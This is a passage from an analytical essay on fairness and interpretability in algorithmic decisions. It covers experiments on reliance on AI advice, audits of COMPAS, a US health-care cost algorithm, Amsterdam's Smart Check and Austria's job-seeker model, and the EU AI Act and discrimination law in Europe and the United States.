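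Explanations may also keep people alert when a system gets worse. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy fell.

### How advice and explanations affect discrimination

People who use a model's advice can also change how errors are distributed across groups. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested before it. Workers who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone. The score also pushed their predictions towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones, an effect that an audit of the score alone would have missed.

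Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations make decisions fairer. They asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, with advice from an AI. The advice was wrong six times, always in line with gender stereotypes. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors. Some participants saw only the advice. Another group also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", and another saw the advice with highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The two kinds of highlights came from two models that gave identical advice about all 14 people, so only the explanations differed.

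Accuracy was between 57% and 60% in all three groups, with no significant differences, but the gender gap in errors varied. Participants who saw only the advice mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gap was 10 points among participants who saw gendered words, and wider than 19 points among those who saw job-related words.

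In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words considered the model less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. This narrowed the gap, but they were no better at choosing which advice to override. They corrected some mistakes about women and made new ones about men. Job-related words made people less likely to correct the model when it mistook a male teacher for a professor. Those highlights were faithful to a model that used only job-related words, so a company could make biased advice more persuasive without fairwashing its model.

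Indirect discrimination is even harder for people to notice. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people detect bias when a model used a protected trait, but not when it used a proxy for one. Explanations also tended to make people agree more with a biased model. Disclosing the problem helped people when the model used a proxy. An auditor's figures may therefore be more useful than an account of the model's reasoning for helping an officer notice proxies such as part-time work. This conclusion is closer to Krishnan's view than to Buijsman's.

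### Lay participants, short tasks and known answers

Most of these participants were members of the public who worked online for small bonuses, such as the five pence that Schoeffer and colleagues paid for each correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced over-reliance, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a loan officer would over-rely on AI advice. But a loan officer with many files to finish in a day also has reasons to save effort.

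Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong half the time in the hotel study and in six of 14 cases in the study of biographies. Someone who works with a 90% accurate model sees a mistake once in ten cases, and her attention may drift between mistakes. A short test is therefore a poor guide to the share of mistakes people would catch at work. Training and experience might help them catch more, or they might lose the skill of judging cases without advice. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested ways of encouraging reflection within single sessions.

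Researchers can count mistakes only in tasks with known answers, such as solving mazes or predicting mathematics scores. Real decisions about who gets a loan or a kidney often have no known answer. The experiments can measure accuracy and compare error rates, but they cannot show whether explanations lead to more just decisions when people disagree about what justice requires. They also do not test whether an applicant could use an explanation to contest a refusal.

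### Separating the AI output from the final decision

When a system's output is almost the same as the decision, such as "refuse this loan", people have little to do except check it. This is another reason for Buijsman's proposal to limit opaque models to other roles.

One of Buijsman's examples is a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and further tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty, but does not predict whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. Buijsman acknowledges that this works only if the doctor can still tell which tests a patient needs. If the system seldom suggested a useful test for women and doctors had stopped thinking of it themselves, they could fully explain a diagnosis that rested on too little evidence.

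His second example is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, which replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The radiologist and the system examined each scan independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged it. This saved work and improved cancer detection. The radiologist could not over-rely on the system's advice because she never saw it. A woman flagged only by the system would get no reason for her recall, but the follow-up tests would provide independent evidence for her diagnosis, whereas a lender has no comparable test for whether someone will repay.

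Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied this kind of division of labour on a larger scale in recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, they randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. More offers do not necessarily mean better decisions, and the AI still influenced what recruiters learned about each applicant. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores another role, in which the AI builds on a person's own reasoning instead of recommending an answer.

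Buijsman's third example comes from health insurance. An AI system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those above a threshold. The company treats the rest as complicated cases. An employee assesses them without AI advice and approves many. Everyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it. Buijsman thinks reliability is enough to justify the automatic payments, since nobody needs to contest an approval.

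But the system also determines whose claims employees assess. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, 900 of them valid. The system pays only valid claims but recognises fewer of them in group B. Employees treat both groups alike and wrongly refuse 10% of the valid claims they assess.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 900 | 900 |
| Claims paid automatically | 800 | 500 |
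| Claims an employee assesses | 200 | 500 |
| Valid claims among those assessed | 100 | 400 |
| Valid claims refused | 10 | 40 |

People in group B with valid claims are four times as likely to be refused as those in group A (4.4% against 1.1%). They also wait longer and must provide more documents, even when the company eventually pays. An employee gave a reason for every refusal, and no employee applied a different standard to anyone. A woman in group B who asks why she was refused might be told that a receipt was missing, but she would not be told that the company pays most group A claims without checking for receipts.

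Buijsman's design can therefore give people explanations for refusals while still allowing discrimination in which claims the system pays automatically. The insurer could check for this discrimination without interpreting the system. It would send employees a random sample of claims from each group, regardless of the claims' scores, and compare the share of each group's valid claims that the system would have paid automatically.

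## What deployed systems have shown

Researchers and journalists have audited a few systems in enough detail to show what went wrong. Four of them are COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending in the United States; a program that picks American patients for extra medical care; a model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam; and an Austrian model that sorted job seekers. The COMPAS formula is secret, but people could read Amsterdam's model, so these cases also give some evidence of how much interpretability helps in practice.

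### COMPAS

Northpointe, now Equivant, designed COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's journalists used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, then looked up their later arrests in public court records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

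ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table gives its results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but a score of 5 or more (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but a score below 5 (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
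| Score of 5 or more, and a new arrest (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Correct predictions (accuracy) | 2,359 of 3,696 (64%) | 1,644 of 2,454 (67%) |

ProPublica wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but that figure is its precision for all defendants, and its accuracy was 65%. ProPublica also found, though this attracted less attention, that about 61% of men with scores of 8 or more reoffended, compared with only 48% of women. A judge who interpreted these scores the same way for both sexes would therefore overestimate women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

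Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races, since precision and accuracy were similar. That matters to a judge, who uses the score to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica answered that defendants see it differently, especially those whom COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals. COMPAS gave 59% of Black defendants a score of 5 or more, compared with 35% of white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct. A larger share of the Black defendants had new arrests, and when base rates differ, an imperfect score with equal precision generally has unequal error rates.

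Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had meant to include only people it could follow for two years. Among those assessed too late for that, it correctly dropped people with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing the 998 lowers the share of defendants with a new arrest from 45% to 36%, and COMPAS's precision from 61% to 52%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the racial gap in error rates remains. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply without noticing the mistake.

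The correction makes COMPAS look less impressive. On Barenstein's figures, its predictions are right 65.8% of the time, but predicting no new arrest for anybody would be right 63.8% of the time. The scores still contain some information, since 52% of people who scored 5 or more had a new arrest, compared with 24% of people with lower scores.

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) tested whether people with similar scores had similar outcomes. Among defendants with low scores, 23% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants had a new arrest during the period the data cover. The gap became statistically detectable after about nine months, and it persisted when the comparison was limited to people with identical scores. The study found no such gap among people with medium or high scores.

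This qualifies Northpointe's reply. If new arrests are a fair measure of reoffending, a low score understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones, which worked in Black defendants' favour, contrary to what ProPublica's complaint might suggest. COMPAS could have done this and still wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release may explain the gap, though they had no data to test this. They add that police may have watched some people more closely than others.

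### What the secrecy of COMPAS concealed

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a score of 5 or more, even after it adjusted for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that this analysis misunderstood how COMPAS treats age. They tried to work out the real effect in three steps:

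1. COMPAS's documentation describes a score that falls by a fixed amount for each year of age.
2. At each age, the people with the lowest scores should be those whose answers to the other questions added nothing. These scores should therefore show the effect of age alone, and lie on a straight line.
3. They lay on a bent line instead. Before rounding, the score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

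When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this estimate of the effect of age, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. Only Northpointe can check this finding, because ProPublica's data contain none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and without them the effect of race can't be separated from the effect of those answers.

The same gap in the data weakens newer findings. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that three methods for estimating causes all showed racial bias against Black and Hispanic people in the COMPAS data. Such methods are better than simply comparing averages, but their results can also be distorted by questionnaire answers that nobody outside Northpointe has seen. ProPublica's analysis had found that Hispanic defendants were less likely than similar white defendants to get a high score, which suggests the conclusion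 depends a good deal on the method.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether COMPAS is better at predicting new arrests than at identifying people who are young or Black. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for new arrests, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, where chance gives 0.5. A formal test did not establish that COMPAS predicted arrests better than it predicted youth, and narrowly failed to do so for race. This result is inconclusive and doesn't prove that COMPAS only picks out young people, but it fits the evidence that age strongly affects the score.

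Publishing the formula would have settled part of this dispute, since anyone could have seen how the score used age. It would also have helped individual defendants. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether clerks had made typing errors or other answers had offset the records. A defendant with a wrongly high score cannot tell what caused it either. But publication would not have removed the gap in error rates. Rudin and colleagues found that a highly interpretable model that used only a defendant's age was just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

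### The health-care program that predicted costs

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider enrolling others in the top 45%.

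The researchers had unusually good access to the software's input data, its scores and the outcome it predicted, and they could link the scores to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for both groups, but Black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill.

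| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the threshold for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Cost was a misleading measure of need for the hospital because equally ill people do not receive equal care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons such as difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and a program that predicted spending more accurately would reproduce this error more closely.

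To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software cannot know in advance. The researchers therefore also trained new models with different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% were Black when it predicted chronic conditions. This near doubling is a more realistic guide than the simulation to what a hospital could gain. The effect on accuracy depends on the outcome measured. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for less of the total cost than those ranked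 highest by the cost model (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but more of the chronic illness (14.8% instead of 10.5%).

Doctors did little to correct the problem, although they made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had ignored doctors' judgement and picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. This is an example of a problem with human oversight, since a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot easily notice that a score means something different for Black patients.

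The software's maker confirmed the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, using the same training method and inputs. Under that version, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores was 84% lower. By contrast, eight leading health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

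An interpretable model would probably not have prevented this failure. A hospital manager reading its list of factors might have found that past surgery and expensive drugs raised a patient's score, but each would have looked like a sensible sign of future cost. To find the fault, she would have needed to know that the model predicted cost and to compare its scores with separate evidence of illness. This case supports Krishnan's view that examining data and outcomes can reveal discrimination without explaining the model's inner steps. It also supports publishing what a system predicts, as the proposals for design publicity recommend.

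### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications with serious errors. More than half of the city's existing investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and officials wanted investigators to visit fewer people and bother fewer honest ones. The officials knew about earlier scandals, including one in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system during a fraud hunt that used an algorithm.

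The city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up contributions from separate factors. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It later gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the model and data on how it had judged real applicants. The journalists confirmed the main results.

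The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups, which is close to requiring equal false positive rates. In the first tests, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

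To correct the model, the city's data scientists reweighted the training data. Among people whose applications had contained significant errors, they gave less weight to those of non-Western nationality and more to those of Western nationality. The model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised to decide after a trial whether the new method was better for residents.

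The live pilot began in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, each of which a caseworker also reviewed. The results were different from those of the tests:

| | Tests after reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Number of people flagged | The city expected a reduction | More than caseworkers flagged |
| Nationality | No gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people | More Dutch people wrongly flagged |

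The model also wrongly flagged women more often than men, the reverse of what the first tests had shown. Lighthouse found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, which the city had not checked for.

The Pulitzer Center article does not establish why the bias reversed. One possible reason is that the model had learned only from people caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who may not have resembled all applicants. The reversal could also have been chance. If a pilot included 800 men and 800 women who had done nothing wrong, and the model's true error rate was 10% for both, about one pilot in three would show a gap of at least 1.4 percentage points, which is the difference between 10% and 11.4%, or a 14% disparity. A trial of this size could reveal a large bias but could not rule out a moderate one.

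The project manager wanted another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with a large bias. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Some opponents would have rejected Smart Check even if the pilot had succeeded. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes people on welfare, had asked the city to abandon it. The council pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the model disproportionate. At that rate, a model that caught 20 of the 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be 94% accurate, but about seven in ten of the people it flagged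 would have done nothing fraudulent. The city would answer that it was looking for serious errors, which are more common than fraud, and that its caseworkers were already investigating many people for no good reason.

Smart Check is the clearest evidence among these cases that interpretability does not guarantee fairness. The city could see how each factor affected a score, but it could not work out from this how many women or migrants the model would wrongly flag among next year's applicants. It found that out by comparing outcomes. Interpretability may still have helped in other ways. The journalists built an imaginary applicant and saw how the model would assess her, and a real applicant could have used the same information to question her score.

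### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a model to predict whether job seekers would find work. Fahimi and colleagues describe how the service sorted job seekers into three classes by their predicted chances.

| Predicted chance of finding work | Support from the service |
|---|---|
| At least 66% | None, because they should find work by themselves |
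| From 25% to 66% | Yes |
| Below 25% | None, because support seemed unlikely to succeed |

The model lowered the predicted chances of finding work for women, people with caring responsibilities and people from outside Europe. Its weights showed this explicitly, so nobody needed special tools to discover it. A defender could reply that the model reflected the labour market, where these groups do face more difficulty. Removing the weights would have made the forecasts less accurate without making any employer fairer.

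But the service also used its forecasts to decide who got support. Suppose that support raises anyone's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points. The service correctly forecasts that, without support, a man has a 28% chance and a woman with the same qualifications has a 22% chance because she looks after a child. If only the man gets support, his chance rises to 38% while hers stays at 22%, and the gap between them grows from 6 points to 16. If the service later retrains its model on the results, the model will predict an even greater disadvantage from caring for a child than before.

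At the upper threshold, the same weights have the opposite effect. A woman with a 63% chance gets support that a similar man with a 69% chance does not. Whether the system leaves women as a whole worse off depends on how many of them are near each threshold and how much they benefit from support. The weights alone are not enough to determine this, but they do show which people to ask about. The effect is clearly harmful for women with the lowest predicted chances, who most need a job centre's help.

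The legal dispute has mainly been about whether the service had the authority to use the system. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered the service to stop using it from the start of 2021. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. One open question was whether counsellors relied so heavily on the model's classes that the software was in effect making the decisions.

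### Failures of accuracy, fairness and purpose

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Modest | Unequal error rates, whose importance people dispute | New arrests stand in for new crimes |
| Health-care program | Good for cost, worse for illness | Black patients had to be sicker to get help | The wrong target for a programme meant to help ill people |
| Smart Check | No better than caseworkers in the pilot | Bias changed direction after the correction | The people affected objected to risk-scoring applicants at all |
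| Austrian model | Not the main objection | Could widen real disadvantages | A forecast of job prospects decided who got help |

Of the four systems, only Smart Check failed its owner's standard of accuracy. The health-care program met its maker's standard by predicting cost accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to measure. Predicting it more accurately would not have fixed the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found, and better data about the labour market would not have fixed the Austrian system.

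Neither of these two systems predicted who would benefit most from help, although an organisation with limited help to offer presumably wants to give it to those people. The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, while the Austrian service assumed that the job seekers with the greatest difficulties would benefit least. Either assumption might be true, but an accurate forecast of illness or unemployment is no evidence for it. An organisation could test its assumption by offering help at random to some people in every risk class and comparing the results. Even then, it might decide on grounds of justice that the worst-off should come first, although they benefit slightly less.

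The objection to COMPAS is harder to classify because it depends on which standard of fairness people accept. Those who accept Northpointe's standard might say the tool's real failure is its modest accuracy, while those who accept ProPublica's consider the tool unfair. Reading the formula would not change either group's view.

Interpretability would therefore have helped most with COMPAS, by letting outsiders settle how it used age and letting defendants find errors in their files. In the Austrian case, readable weights made the system easy to object to. In the other two cases, the important discoveries came from comparing a model's outputs with what happened to people. Auditors could do this without interpreting the model, but they needed the outputs, the outcomes, each person's group and, in the hospital's case, a second measure of need.

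### What case records leave out

These failures came to light only after someone gained access to the records. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and Amsterdam released its model in response to an open-records request. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that held the necessary data. Private lenders and employers usually have no duty to show their records to journalists, and the people their models wrongly reject seldom learn enough to complain. An industry may therefore have no known failures only because nobody has audited its systems.

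The known cases cannot show how common such failures are. Journalists have more reason to investigate a system that seems to be harming people than one that works well, so the known cases look worse than the average system. But they also leave out the most secretive organisations, whose systems may be worse still. Even in criminal justice, where the stakes are high, auditing was rare for years. According to ProPublica, a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods found that researchers had usually tested each method in only one or two American studies, often written by its developers.

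Audited records also have gaps. Broward County's data show whether released defendants were arrested again, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* warns that a test on released defendants may therefore misrepresent how well COMPAS assesses all defendants. The four cases do not include a proper test of interpretability either, which would require two versions of a system that differed only in whether people could understand them.

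Assessments of a system can also overlook the process it replaced. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to using caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by 2025.

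## What the law asks for and what claimants can prove

Amsterdam chose how to measure fairness in Smart Check and how much bias to accept. The EU's AI Act will place duties on such systems, but it leaves both choices to the organisations that build and use them. Discrimination law goes further, because a court must decide whether a particular practice was lawful. Neither requires an organisation to use a model that people can understand, though the law sometimes obliges it to give reasons.

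### Duties under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer*, which uses it. If the lender buys its model from a software company, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Most of the design requirements for high-risk systems apply to the provider.

*Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A tool that was right only 66% of the time, like COMPAS, might be acceptable if no other tool did much better. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

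*Article 10* requires providers to look for biases in their data that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Providers must also consider what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This second requirement is valuable because it would have made the developer of the American health-care program think about whether cost was a good measure of need.

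Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that the Act does not define "bias" either. He warns that developers can pick whichever fairness measure makes their system look fair, because the measures conflict. He thinks the technical standards still in preparation would help make the duties more specific.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and any features that help to explain an output "where applicable". A provider could apparently sell an opaque model without an explanation tool, as long as the lender could tell what a score of 30% meant. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) criticises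 the Act for being vague about how much transparency is sufficient.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the Act's term for over-reliance. The experiments with recruiters and hotel reviews suggest that this awareness may not achieve much, since people who knew that the advice could be wrong were still poor at spotting which advice to reject. The article does not require anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch.

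These four articles set only one number, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

### When the duties apply, and data for finding bias

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

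The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using a model from 2026 for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a new version of Smart Check, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amending law also changed the rules on data for finding bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and some other traits, which a lender may need to compare error rates. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new *Article 4a* keeps this permission and extends it to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. It already applies, so the lender can now use this data to test a model it bought from someone else.

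To use the exception, the lender must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must keep the data secure, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. It may not give other parties access to them, which could make an independent audit difficult. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the exception to remain limited to what was strictly necessary, and the final text uses those words.

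Article 4a allows the lender to look for bias but does not require it to. The special restrictions do not cover sex or age, so the lender does not need this exception to compare men with women.

### Proving indirect discrimination in Europe

European discrimination law applies to a lender whether or not it uses AI, and a claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. A claim of indirect discrimination has three steps:

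1. The claimant shows that an apparently neutral practice puts her group at a particular disadvantage.
2. If her evidence is strong enough to suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the organisation.
3. The organisation must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

A case from 1989 shows how a claimant can complete the first two steps without understanding the system. The Danish company Danfoss paid some workers extra for qualities such as flexibility, but they could not tell how it calculated the supplements. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, women need only show a difference in average pay across a fairly large number of workers. The employer must then prove that its system does not discriminate.

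A woman refused a loan knows only her own result. In 2012 the Court considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else or why. But a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggested discrimination. This helps claimants a little, but much less than figures on several thousand applicants would.

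The lender first needs reasons at the third step. Bilka, a German department store, made it harder for part-time workers, most of whom were women, to get a company pension. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the store had to show that the rule met a real business need and was necessary to meet it. A lender whose model penalises part-time work could have to show the same, and it cannot do that if it does not know about the penalty.

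A lender may not be able to defend a model just by showing that it is accurate overall. Suppose that the penalty for part-time work causes most of the gap between men and women, and that a model without it would classify 899 of 1,000 borrowers correctly instead of 900. The lender would struggle to show that the penalty was necessary. It could discover how little the penalty adds to accuracy by retraining the model without data on working hours, and it wouldn't need to follow either model's calculations. But it would first have to suspect that working hours were the cause of the gap.

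Accuracy is an even weaker defence against a claim of direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows an organisation to justify. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because the groups' average risks differed. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the Court struck down the exception that had allowed this, even though insurers could support the prices with statistics. The same principle could stop a lender from equalising error rates by setting a more lenient threshold for women.

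Meding says it is still an open question whether the Court recognises discrimination that arises only from a combination of traits. If a model wrongly refused younger women and older men, a claim based on sex or age alone might therefore fail.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has a similar procedure. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had no evidence that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. Once a claimant has shown a disparity, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer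 proves this, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with a smaller disparity.

Model 2 would approve 88% of men and 72% of women. Federal hiring guidelines use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so Model 2 would narrowly pass despite its very unequal error rates. But the rule is only a guide. A court could still accept the gap as evidence of a disparity, because a difference of 16 percentage points between two groups of 500 people would almost never arise by chance.

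The lender might then defend Model 2 by pointing to its 90% accuracy. The claimant could reply that Model 1 is equally accurate and approves 80% of each sex. Lawyers call such a model a *less discriminatory alternative*, and model multiplicity means that one often exists. But to find one, the claimant needs the lender's data, which she will usually have to get through the court, and someone who can train models on them. Courts have not settled how much accuracy or profit a company must give up for a fairer model.

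Under the 1991 law, a claimant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. But if she shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the process as a whole. An employer therefore gains little by arguing that its model is too opaque to analyze in parts. The law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, so an employer with a discriminatory test may have to replace it instead of correcting its results.

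Claimants have already sued over AI systems under these rules. Derek Mobley, who said he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. One rejection had arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, and the judge treated the timing as a sign that software had made the decision. In May 2025 she allowed a claim of age discrimination to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley got that far without seeing how the software worked, though the judge did not decide whether it discriminated.

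### The federal order and Colorado's law

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to start removing them from regulations. An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still sue their employers over disparate impact. The law on lending is less certain. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending, allows them. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under that act, proposed a rule stating that the act does not allow such claims.

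States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its automated lending decisions. According to the state's attorney general, the company's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Investigators needed to know about this input, but not how the model combined all its inputs.

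Colorado went furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state later backed away from it. In another order in December 2025, Trump objected that the law might force AI models to produce false results. This objection is weaker where the records are biased, as with the villagers who had never seen a doctor.

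Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 act, on 14 May 2026. The 2024 act was due to start on 30 June, so it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the bill, told CBS News (2026) that the original law had been "pretty aggressive".

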